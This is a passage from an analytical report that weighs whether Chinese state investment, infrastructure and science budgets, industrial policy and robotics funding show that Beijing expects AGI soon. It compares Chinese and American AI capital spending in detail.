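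The NDRC's decision suggests that officials care more about who owns the labs than about how much the labs can raise. If they mainly wanted to get money to the labs quickly, they might have let Americans invest without voting rights, as Liang did with Tencent. The decision also helps explain why state investors are becoming more important. When American funds can't invest, the remaining investors supply a larger share of the money, even if their views on AGI haven't changed.

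### AGI, successful companies or oversight?

DeepSeek's autumn round is the best evidence that the state is betting on AGI. State-owned companies invested 28.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek, whose founder says he cares only about intelligence, and accepted almost no say in how he spends it. Investors who believed DeepSeek would reach AGI might well agree to those terms. The sum is about 5 per cent of what China would spend in a year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, which is a lot for a minority stake in one company.

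Investors who wanted a quick profit might accept the same terms. DeepSeek's share price rose by about 45 per cent between the two rounds, and a stock-market listing was getting closer. CITIC Securities could expect fees from that listing, and China Mobile and China Telecom a large customer. Executives at all three companies had good reasons to invest even if they thought AGI was decades away.

So many large state institutions probably would not have bought into DeepSeek against the leadership's wishes. But permission is much weaker evidence than an order, and some state investors felt free to stay out. If the Politburo had decided that funding DeepSeek was essential to winning a race, those investors would probably have accepted Liang's partnership even if they disliked it.

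The idea that the state backs successful national champions explains more of the pattern. State funds approached DeepSeek after it had surprised the world, and the national AI fund reached Moonshot after its value had multiplied. Zhipu is a partial exception because local governments invested before it was worth tens of billions of dollars, though after it had completed many funding rounds. A state that simply likes to own part of its best technology companies would behave much the same way.

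This explanation works less well for the fund's special terms in June. A billion yuan added little to DeepSeek's research budget, since Liang alone put in 20 times as much. Even if DeepSeek's value rose tenfold, the fund would gain only about 9 billion yuan, a small sum by the government's standards. The vote and the direct shareholding cost very little and gave the state a legal place inside the company that no other outside investor had. Oversight therefore explains the stake better than a bet on AGI does.

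State bodies have bought oversight this way before, taking 1 per cent "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, usually with a board seat. They wanted influence over news and video, and the purchases had nothing to do with AGI. Leaders who expected AGI would want to watch the labs closely, but so would leaders who wanted to censor content or keep technology in the country.

Still, Beijing can control these companies without owning any shares. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The NDRC told Moonshot to refuse American money without needing a vote at the company. The national AI fund may also have had a more mundane reason for buying shares directly, since some state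 investors dislike partnerships run by a private founder. And the freedom to sell shares is useful to an ordinary investor, but not to one that plans to stay and oversee the company.

The jump from 2 to 27 per cent is hard to explain as the state buying oversight, because the fund already had its vote and the state-owned companies in Liang's partnership spent nearly 30 times as much as the fund without getting one. Their investment makes the AGI explanation somewhat more likely than it was in June. But 27 per cent isn't high for China, where most private-equity capital now comes from state-affiliated investors.

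Large investments can bring influence even without voting rights. A lab that has state telecoms companies as shareholders, rents their data centres and needs government permission to list its shares would struggle to refuse a request from Beijing. This influence would be useful to leaders who weren't sure about AGI, because they could let private investors pay for most of the research now and demand more control if it started to succeed.

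## How does AI rank among Beijing's other spending priorities?

Leaders who expected AGI soon would probably take money from other goals to reach it faster, as China did in 1958 when it put the nuclear bomb ahead of the rest of its reconstruction. Current investment plans show little sign of this. Officials expect about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes for gas, water, drainage and heating between 2026 and 2030, a trillion more than they expect for computing.

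### Pipes, water and power

Pipes and computing both belong to the Six Networks, Beijing's main infrastructure programme for these five years.

| Network | Investment, 2026–2030 | Average per year | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Over 6 trillion yuan | 1.2 trillion | Water ministry's estimate of what the network needs |
| Power grid | Over 5 trillion | 1 trillion | Expected investment |
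| Underground pipes | About 5 trillion | 1 trillion | NDRC forecast |
| Computing | 4 trillion | 0.8 trillion | NDRC forecast, mainly companies' own money |
| Communications and logistics | Roughly 5–7 trillion | 1–1.4 trillion | What remains of the total |
| All six | 25–27 trillion | 5–5.4 trillion | Estimates by the press and brokers |

The state broadcaster CRI (2026) reported the water ministry's estimate in Hindi, and the power-grid figure comes from Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026). *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (Zhao, 2026) reports a projected 25 trillion yuan for the whole programme, while Herald Business' *China to invest $1.03tr in nationwide infrastructure push* cites 26.9 trillion from the broker Yangtze Securities. Computing therefore makes up about 15 per cent of the total.

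Growth in spending may be a better guide to changing priorities than its size, because a country always has to spend a lot on basics such as water pipes. Another broker, China Securities, estimates that the six networks together will cost nearly 50 per cent more than the same sectors did in 2021–2025, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026). The largest grid company, State Grid, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan, an increase of 40 per cent (IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026)). Spending on water is growing more slowly, since China had already invested 5.68 trillion yuan in it over the previous five years (Xinhua's *China to accelerate modern water network development during 2026-2030* (2026)).

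According to an AI-generated summary published with Zhao's article, a third broker, Caitong Securities, projected a rise of 50.9 per cent for computing, compared with 108 per cent for pipes. Such a summary is a poor source, but if the numbers are right, computing is growing at about the average rate for the programme and pipes twice as fast.

The Straits Times reports that flood defences and water diversion will rely mainly on government bonds and loans from state policy banks, while companies pay for most of the power, computing and communications networks. Many companies want data centres but none can make money from a flood barrier, so this split doesn't mean leaders value reservoirs more than AI. But the computing network costs the treasury fairly little, so leaders haven't had to give up much to get it. That would change if Beijing adopted the draft Bloomberg described, which relied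 mainly on government bonds and state funds.

Even if China has an AGI programme, only some of its spending on the power grid would be part of it. Chinese data centres already use almost twice as much electricity as the Three Gorges Dam produces, and officials want new transmission lines to bring them cheap clean power. Spending on the grid and computing together comes to at least 9 trillion yuan. However, the grid plan also covers weak rural lines, city distribution networks and electricity trading between provinces, and China would need most of that even if it installed no new AI chips.

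Weak investment across the economy makes this comparison less informative. Investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery fell by 5.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, and property investment fell by 18 per cent, Herald Business reports. Builders and steelmakers have spare capacity, so pipes and data centres can both expand without taking workers or materials from each other. An anonymous government adviser told Reuters that the programme had "little economic justification" and that some of his colleagues would rather spend the money on people. If the Six Networks are taking money from anything, it may be from help for households, and that applies as much to the spending on pipes as to the spending on computing.

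### Defence, science and new fridges

Government budgets are a better test of Beijing's priorities because public money is scarce. Interest payments made up almost a fifth of the central government's own spending in 2025, according to *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026), an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China.

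Defence is the obvious competing priority. The national defence budget for 2026 is 1.94 trillion yuan, 6.9 per cent more than China spent in 2025 (CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026)). China's Ministry of Finance planned 426.4 billion yuan of central spending on science and technology across all fields, including AI (*Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026)). Local governments have their own science budgets.

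Science is the fastest-growing major item in the central budget, with a planned rise of 10 per cent in 2026 against an average of 5.5 per cent. Asia Society's *China 5* notes that planned science spending has risen by 10 per cent a year since 2024, even though money has been tight, and takes this as a clear signal of strategic priority, which it probably is. But the increase for 2026 comes to about 39 billion yuan, while central defence spending is rising by about 125 billion. In 2025 defence spent its full budget but the science ministries did not, so science spending actually rose by 7.1 per cent that year.

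Over a longer period the change looks small. Science took 8 per cent of central spending in 2008 and will take about 9.4 per cent in 2026, according to Asia News Network's *China's sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). MERICS added up central and local budgets for 2019 to 2025, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's rise to fame. It found that science spending grew by 27 per cent, not much faster than total spending, which grew by 20 per cent. Defence grew by almost half and social security by 51 per cent. MERICS thinks the 2026 budget may mark the point at which science became a higher priority.

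The 2026 budget raises central funding for basic research by 16.3 per cent to about 116.9 billion yuan and cuts funding for applied research by 13.3 per cent to about 156.9 billion. Officials seem willing to give up some near-term results for discoveries that may take decades. A three-year sprint to AGI would require nearly the reverse, although some of the basic research will be on AI. Pan Jiaofeng, who studies science policy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained the budget in terms of self-reliance, saying that China can't buy or borrow core technologies such as chips and basic software.

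The government is also borrowing 250 billion yuan in 2026 to subsidise people who trade in old cars, fridges and phones for new ones. That is more than four times the capital of the national AI fund, and the state will spend it in one year rather than the fund's thirteen. Leaders could redirect this money much more easily than pensions or soldiers' pay. Extra cash wouldn't quickly produce more advanced chips, so leaders may think AI already gets as much as it can use. But they chose to support consumer demand with money they could have spent on engineers, electricity or high-bandwidth memory.

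### Solar panels, electric cars and chips

Beijing has promoted many industries before AI, and Wang argues that it is now using the same approach it used for solar panels and electric vehicles. These campaigns tend to follow a pattern. Central leaders name a priority, and local officials, who want promotions and tax revenue, rush to support companies in their own area. Soon too many companies are making the same thing, so prices fall and the weaker firms close or merge.

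The copying doesn't depend on detailed orders from Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, a study of Chinese state support, traces it to how local economies and budgets work, which gives officials their own reasons to back local producers. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford University brief on research by the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, warns that local policies driven by imitation or politics risk duplication.

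Provinces responded quickly to the Six Networks programme, which the Politburo endorsed in April 2026. By late November, Sichuan had prepared more than 1,000 projects worth over 2 trillion yuan, Hunan 3,130 worth over 1.1 trillion and Hubei more than 5,000 worth over 3 trillion, according to People's Daily Online's *6つのネットワークの構築が全面推進 複数の省が1兆元超プロジェクトの実施を決定* (2026). These three provinces have about 15 per cent of China's people, but their lists add up to nearly a quarter of the projected national total. If the other provinces planned as much per person, the combined lists would far exceed that total. The lists include reservoirs as well as data centres, and submitting one mostly shows that a governor is responding to Beijing.

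AI has already reached the later steps of the pattern, with company failures as well as underused data centres. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Many were probably tiny, or had added "AI" to their names to attract subsidies. She sees waste on this scale as a normal part of how Beijing builds an industry, so she doesn't take the failures as proof that the policy has gone wrong.

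Chips are a partial exception, because central officials have more control over Big Fund III than over most industrial support.

If Beijing supports AI in much the same way as it supported solar panels, that support is weak evidence that Chinese leaders expect AGI, since no one thinks they expected solar panels to transform every kind of work. The central government ran its atomic bomb programme very differently, through a commission that could take people and materials from anyone, and it could set up a similar body for AI. This weakens the objection that the Chinese state has only one way of promoting a technology and would use it for AGI as well, though the objection is partly true of provincial governments.

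China routinely spends large sums on industrial support. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), puts the total at about 4 per cent of GDP a year. *Red Ink*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gives a much lower estimate of at least 1.73 per cent of GDP, or $248 billion, in 2019. Even the lower figure was slightly more than an independent estimate of China's defence spending that year.

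The two studies differ mainly in what they count and how conservative their methods are. Garcia-Macia and colleagues used companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate the value of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. CSIS deliberately used a conservative method, and its total depends heavily on assumptions about items such as below-market credit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, measured support as a share of company revenue. Rhodium Group cites its finding that support equalled 4.5 per cent of revenue for Chinese companies in 13 sectors between 2005 and 2019, compared with 0.69 per cent for companies in OECD countries. The 4.5 per cent figure looks similar to the IMF's but measures something different.

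Four per cent of China's current GDP would be about 5.6 trillion yuan a year, ten times the amount needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. China's leaders could therefore pay for an AI programme that matched that share by redirecting a tenth of their existing industrial support. In practice it would be harder, because much of the support comes as tax breaks and discounted land, which can't be spent on AI chips.

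AI's share of the 5.6 trillion yuan isn't known, but cheap credit gives an idea of the scale. If Bank of China charged its AI customers one percentage point less than the market rate on all 545.6 billion yuan of their credit, the discount would be worth about 5.5 billion yuan a year, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Receiving a subsidy doesn't set a company apart either, since more than 98 per cent of the companies listed on China's mainland stock exchanges received one in 2020, according to research that Rhodium Group cites.

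### Robots or general models?

State-affiliated investors supplied over 90 per cent of the capital that Zerone tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, so their choices largely determine which start-ups investment funds can support. The state's share was already nearly four-fifths the year before ChatGPT was released, so its dominance isn't a response to recent progress in AI. The 2025 figure covers pledges to funds in every industry and doesn't separate general models from robots or medicines. It excludes money that companies like Tencent invest directly.

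The mandates of the larger public funds are somewhat more informative. AI is one priority among several for the 100 billion yuan national venture capital fund. Wang counts more than 25 deals by its regional sub-funds so far, in chips, quantum technology, drugs, AI and other fields.

The city of Beijing's fund for AI and robotics may also reach 100 billion yuan, but over 15 years, or less than 7 billion a year. *Beijing Sets Up USD13.7 Billion Fund to Invest in AI, Robotics Startups* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the city launched the fund on the same day as a plan to put 10,000 robots to work by 2027. Officials wanted the robots first in research and education, then in car factories and shops, and perhaps later in homes and elder care.

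Shanghai has a fund for large language models, which can buy stakes in companies that make foundation models or models for particular industries. *Shanghai Sets Up Embodied Intelligence, LLM Funds With USD140.8 Million Each* (Jin, 2024) reports that the fund started with 1 billion yuan. The city gave its embodied-AI fund the same amount. Both are small compared with the 100 billion yuan that Shanghai set aside for funds covering chips, drugs and AI. A single DeepSeek funding round raised more than 100 times the language-model fund's starting capital.

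Investors put 93.5 billion yuan into Chinese robotics, or "embodied AI", in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion*. There were 322 deals, averaging 290 million yuan each. DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 65 billion yuan in the same six months.

The early lead in robot funding doesn't clearly show that China prefers robots to general intelligence. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about another 130 billion yuan in the months that followed, so robots probably won't lead for the year as a whole. The two also overlap, because robot companies are spending some of their money on their own large models, and some Chinese scientists think giving AI a robot body is the best route to AGI.

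Only part of the state's contribution to these totals is known. State-linked investors put about 29.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek over two rounds. In embodied AI, Yicai names the national AI fund as an investor in two companies and reports that local state investors have backed at least 12, but it doesn't give their share of the money. Among private investors, the venture capital firm HongShan joined 20 funding rounds in six months, and Meituan and its affiliates backed seven companies.

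How robotics funding is distributed is more revealing than its total. Twenty-two embodied-AI companies are now worth more than $1 billion each, and people in the industry expect many of them to fail once a few find customers. This pattern resembles the early years of electric cars. Funding for general models is much more concentrated, which fits a race to AGI better, but Liang and private investors supplied most of it.

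### Could a bet on AGI be too cheap to notice?

Someone who thinks Beijing expects AGI might say that the sacrifice test is too strict, because an early bet on AGI needn't displace other spending. China can support a few research institutes and buy small stakes in labs without cancelling a reservoir, and companies are already paying for most of the data centres. The Manhattan Project also looked affordable at first, and became hugely expensive only once the army was building factories.

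This reply works well for leaders who are unsure about AGI or expect it in ten years or more. They would have good reason to spend a little now and wait, and their budgets would look much like China's. So the lack of sacrifice doesn't rule out the options explanation and, if anything, supports it.

The reply is much weaker for leaders who expect AGI within about three years and think it matters who gets there first. They would already be near the expensive stage. Spending little would leave the outcome to companies that also have products to sell, and losing would do far more harm than delaying a few water projects. But Chen reports that in July 2026 Xi urged financial firms to back "hard technology" at an early stage, with small sums and a long horizon. That was general guidance for all technology investment, but a leader who expected AGI that soon wouldn't normally give it.

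In the invented example, the analyst began with a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders expected AGI soon. Suppose she thinks 60 per cent of governments that expected it would still show no visible sacrifice, because private companies were paying or the programme was at an early stage. She thinks 95 per cent of other governments would show none. Seeing no sacrifice would then lower her estimate to about 14 per cent. If she found the cheap-bet argument more convincing and raised the 60 per cent to 85, her estimate would fall only to about 18 per cent.

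Budgets also can't show a sacrifice of chips, which China is much shorter of than savings or idle builders.

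## How does China's spending compare with that of the United States?

Four American companies expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is more than the 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) that China's planners expect the whole country to invest in computing over five years. ChinaTalk's Skeptic used earlier figures for this gap to argue that China has nothing like America's "AGI fever".

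The press often compares government spending in one country with company spending in the other. Bloomberg, for example, wrote that China's draft $295 billion plan "pales in comparison" with the $725 billion that American companies had planned for 2026, though it explained that the Chinese sum covers five years and leaves out firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The table compares company spending and government spending separately. It uses 2026 exchange rates of 6.7 to 6.8 yuan to the dollar, which value the yuan slightly higher than the rough rate of seven used so far.

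| | Year | Who pays | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | | | | |
| United States | 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | All capex, including warehouses and offices | $720–740 billion |
| China | 2026, partly projected | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | All capex; for ByteDance, mainly AI infrastructure | $100–140 billion |
| **Governments** | | | | |
| United States | Yearly average, mid-2020s | Federal government | Chip subsidies and AI research, without tax relief | About $15 billion |
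| China, existing funds | Yearly average | Central and local state investors | Big Fund III and local funds' AI investments | About $18 billion |
| China, draft plan | Yearly average, 2026–2030 | Mostly government bonds and state funds | State-led data centres | $59 billion |
| **Totals** | | | | |
| United States | 2026 | The four companies, SpaceX and the federal government | As above, plus all of SpaceX's capex | About $830 billion |
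| China, official forecast | Yearly average, 2026–2030 | Mainly companies | Computing network | $118 billion |

### Company against company

Most of the American figures below come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The figure for Microsoft's third-quarter spending comes from a Financial Times report, which Finance.ua relayed in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

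| | July–September 2026 | Whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion | About $37 billion, if the last quarter matches the third |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | About $35 billion, at the pace of April to September |
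| ByteDance | Not published | $29 billion budget, perhaps up to $70 billion |

The American companies have raised their spending plans a lot since January, when Fitzgerald put the total at just over $640 billion. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending could pass $1 trillion.

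Chinese companies are also spending much more than before. Tencent's capex was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025 (Reuters, *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, 2026). Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and 50.5 billion in the third (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). Together, Tencent and Alibaba spent about 9 per cent as much in the third quarter as the four American companies.

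ByteDance may be spending more than either, but it isn't publicly listed and doesn't publish comparable accounts. In May 2026 it raised its planned capex for the year by at least a quarter, partly to cover more expensive memory chips, as Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, puts its AI infrastructure budget at about 200 billion yuan. Bloomberg later reported that the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

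With ByteDance's budget included, the three Chinese companies would spend about $100 billion in 2026, or 14 per cent of the American total. If ByteDance raised its budget to $70 billion, they would spend about $140 billion, or 19 per cent. Adding Baidu, the other large Chinese internet company with its own AI models, would hardly change these shares, because its capex was only a few billion yuan a quarter in 2025.

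Alibaba is spending faster than it pledged to in early 2025, but its spending has fallen relative to Amazon's. The pledge was for more than 380 billion yuan over three years, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic worked out at $17.5 billion a year. That was equal to 22 per cent of the $77.8 billion that Amazon had spent in 2024. By 2026 Alibaba was spending at about twice the pledged rate, and it spent the equivalent of nearly a third of the pledge between April and September. But Amazon's capex has nearly tripled since 2024, so Alibaba's spending is now equal to about 16 per cent of Amazon's.

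These accounts leave out some Chinese spending. Tencent made large advance payments for computing power in the third quarter and recorded them under operating cash flow, not capex. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that the company's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan with these payments and plus 16.9 billion without them, so they came to 86 billion yuan, more than its capex for the quarter. Adding them would raise Tencent and Alibaba's combined spending from 9 to 15 per cent of the American total. But some of this money may pay for equipment that Tencent will count as capex when it arrives, and American companies also have large commitments outside capex. Fitzgerald notes that Google has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases.

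Chinese companies' capex also leaves out the chips they rent abroad. When a Chinese lab rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it records a running cost, and the data centre's owner records the capex. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). New American rules may prevent that, but until they take effect, Chinese companies' own capex understates how much they pay for AI.

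Capex also includes things that have little to do with AI. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter was for its cloud business, and much of the rest probably went to warehouses and delivery. Tencent's total includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). The totals also depend on what counts as a purchase. Fitzgerald includes equipment that Amazon acquires through long leases and gets a quarterly total of $210 billion for the four companies, while the Financial Times gets $207 billion. None of these differences would close a gap of more than five to one.

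### Government against government

China's Big Fund III, at about $48 billion, is almost as large as the main American chip subsidy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that build chip plants in the United States and $11 billion for research, to be awarded over about five years.

That averages $10 billion a year, against about $5 billion for Big Fund III if its shareholders pay in evenly over a decade. American chip subsidies are also mostly grants, whereas the Big Fund hopes to get its money back. The law passed about four months before ChatGPT came out, and its supporters mainly wanted to reduce dependence on factories in Asia. Like South Korea's plan, it involves heavy spending on chips with no apparent link to AGI.

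The US federal government spends far less directly on AI research. In the mid-2020s it budgeted roughly $3 billion a year for civilian work and a little under $2 billion for the Defense Department's main AI programmes. The total would be much higher under a wider definition of military AI, since the Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, much of it for drones. China's science ministry planned to spend about $70 million a year on average on the AI megaproject, but that was one programme among many, and China publishes no comparable total for military AI.

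The US government now buys shares in technology companies too. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act and a related military programme. Adding the stake to the CHIPS money would therefore count most of it twice, as happens when people add China's national AI fund to Big Fund III. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

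Tax relief is probably worth more than either country's research grants, but its cost is hard to measure. The United States gives companies a tax credit for building chip plants. Congress raised the credit in 2025 from 25 to 35 per cent of the cost, so a company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying plant can get $3.5 billion back. The credit has no overall limit, so nobody knows its final cost.

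Congress also allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately. If a company buys $100 billion of servers that it would otherwise have deducted in equal parts over five years, it saves $21 billion in tax in the first year, at the federal rate of 21 per cent, rather than $4.2 billion. It then pays $4.2 billion more tax in each of the next four years because it has no deductions left for the servers. This is in effect an interest-free loan of $16.8 billion, which is worth about $1.9 billion at 5 per cent interest.

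In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking. If the same share of the four companies' 2026 capex did, and all of it qualified for the deductions, they would defer as much as $80 billion of tax. The lasting benefit would be about $9 billion. These are upper estimates, since some of the equipment is abroad and a company needs enough taxable profit to use the deductions. But deferred taxes may make up a large part of America's public support for AI, and comparisons with China rarely include them.

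China's existing public investment, including local government spending, is probably somewhat larger than the American figure without tax relief. If a little under a quarter of the 7.7 trillion yuan committed to guidance funds went to AI-related firms, that would average about 90 billion yuan, or $13 billion, a year over two decades. This estimate is generous, because funds don't invest everything their owners commit and many "AI-related" firms do other work. Adding Big Fund III brings the Chinese total to about $18 billion a year. American states also help, mainly by exempting data centres from sales taxes.

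The draft plan for the computing network would make a much bigger difference. Its 2 trillion yuan comes to $59 billion a year, about four times the US federal government's $15 billion for chips and AI research. As a share of GDP, the plan alone would be about six times as large as that federal spending. The state would supply only part of this money, and rent from the data centres could repay some of the state's share. The plan is also unconfirmed.

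So the Chinese state would probably outspend the American one on AI if it adopted the plan, and it may already do so if spending by state-owned telecoms companies counts as public. Without the plan, and with American tax relief included, the two states may spend similar amounts. China's lead is clearer in industrial support overall. CSIS estimated that Chinese support in 2019 was at least $248 billion, over twice the American amount, though its study predates the CHIPS Act.

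### Total against total

The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan, which Xinhua describes as new direct investment, is the most convenient Chinese total. Over five years it averages 800 billion yuan, or $118 billion, a year. That is about 16 per cent of the $725 billion that the four American companies had planned after their first-quarter results, and about 16 per cent of the midpoint of their October range. The draft state plan's $59 billion a year is about 8 per cent of either figure.

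The forecast is probably too low to cover all Chinese AI spending. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance alone may spend between $100 billion and $140 billion in 2026, as much as the forecast's annual average for the whole country. The NDRC may have left out data centres abroad, or some of what the companies buy may fall outside its definition of a computing network. The five-year average also doesn't show any growth, so it may be too high for 2026 and too low for 2030.

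Another way to estimate the total is to add the three companies' capital spending to the spending in the draft plan, which excludes private firms. The result is $160 billion to $200 billion a year, but the plan may never take effect, and the estimate omits companies such as Huawei and Baidu.

The American total is incomplete as well. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. Adding SpaceX and federal spending to the four companies' spending brings the American total for 2026 to about $830 billion, which still excludes Oracle and other firms that build data centres for AI labs. China's spending is about 14 per cent of that on the NDRC's forecast, or 19 to 24 per cent if the companies and the draft plan are added together.

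Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) mentions a projection that American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. If that is a running total from the mid-2020s, the 4 trillion yuan forecast for China would be about a fifth of it. But Brookings doesn't specify the first year, and the Chinese forecast runs a year longer.

### What lower prices would change

A dollar may buy more computing in China than in the United States. Bloomberg attributes the lower cost of Chinese data centres to cheaper labour, components and construction, and to local government incentives, but doesn't estimate the difference. The adjustments below therefore rely on assumptions. They start from the NDRC's $118 billion a year and $730 billion for the four American companies.

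| Adjustment | Assumption | Chinese spending as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| None | Market exchange rate | 16% |
| Construction | Chinese buildings cost half as much | 22% |
| Construction and dearer chips | As above, and computing equipment costs 50% more for the same performance | 18% |
| Construction and cheaper chips | As above, but computing equipment costs 25% less for the same performance | 25% |
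| Purchasing power | Everything costs about half as much | 31% |
| Size of economy | Each country's spending as a share of its GDP | 25% |

Cheap construction makes only a limited difference because buildings take up less of the budget than equipment. In the third quarter Google spent about 35 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on data centres and the rest on servers and networking. If Chinese companies divided their money the same way, about $41 billion of the $118 billion would go on buildings. At half the American price, the same buildings would cost about $83 billion in the United States, which would raise China's spending to the equivalent of $159 billion.

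Chip prices matter more, and they could move the comparison either way. Chinese suppliers may charge less per chip, but their chips are usually slower than the newest American ones, so a buyer needs more of them, and more cables and networking equipment. If the same computing power cost 50 per cent more in China, most of the advantage from cheap buildings would disappear.

Some of the growth in Chinese spending reflects higher prices rather than extra computing. According to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), Alibaba's capex grew by 60 per cent in a year partly because chip components had become more expensive. The timing of its orders also affected the total. American companies have faced higher memory prices too.

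Cheap electricity hardly affects the comparison of capex, because companies pay for it as they use it. The saving is also small compared with the cost of a data centre. Power in Inner Mongolia costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industrial users pay roughly 8 cents on average. At those prices, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would save about $260 million, but it costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip.

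Chinese AI chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt and the American site Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200, so the Huawei site needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it spends as much on electricity per calculation as Colossus 2 would at more than 12 cents.

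Economists usually compare living standards with purchasing-power exchange rates, which adjust for the lower cost of haircuts, rent and much else in China. About 3.5 yuan buys there what a dollar buys in the United States. At that rate, 800 billion yuan would be worth about $229 billion, or 31 per cent of American spending. This overstates China's AI spending, because the rate reflects prices across the whole economy, and Chinese companies can't buy memory chips or Nvidia processors at a similar discount.

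China also has a smaller economy at market exchange rates. The NDRC's 800 billion yuan is nearly 0.6 per cent of China's GDP, while $730 billion is about 2.3 per cent of America's. As a share of GDP, the gap is therefore about four to one instead of six to one. Adjusting these shares for purchasing power would be wrong, because each is already based on the country's own prices. American companies earn money around the world and build some of their data centres abroad, so the size of the American economy is only a rough guide to what they can afford.

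American companies spend more than three times the expected annual cost of China's whole computing network, even with the most generous adjustment.

### What private spending reveals about a government

The four American companies have made much larger sacrifices for AI than either government. Between January and September 2026, they spent $496.7 billion in cash on data centres and other lasting assets, almost all of the $498 billion their businesses brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that period, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Similar sacrifices in a state budget would be strong evidence that leaders had decided AI mattered more than their other goals, but company executives made these decisions and shareholders bear the risk.

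Shareholders don't all agree with those decisions. The companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after they published their third-quarter results, Finance.ua reports. Executives can keep spending only while they have cash or the support of lenders or shareholders. Total spending depends on what many people expect from AI and how much they fear that a competitor will achieve it first.

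Brookings describes this spending as a "giant, risky bet on AGI". Some of it certainly is, because several American AI companies openly aim to build AGI. But customers' demand for cloud computing also explains much of the spending. In October, Amazon's executives defended their plans by forecasting that the cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted how often companies mentioned superintelligence on their calls with investors and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence of what executives believe, since investors may prefer to hear about revenue, but it shows that a company can justify this level of spending without mentioning AGI.

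Alibaba gives similar reasons. Eddie Wu calls AGI the company's ultimate goal, but he also expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years, according to 饶. He wants Alibaba's cloud business to earn more than $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030, a plan an executive could support even if he thought AGI was impossible.

Chinese companies' spending also depends on what they can buy. In September 2026 Alibaba announced that it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Two months later Washington announced its rules against renting advanced chips abroad, which The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes as a draft. Within days Wu said that Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt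 target and cut its capital spending, TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports.

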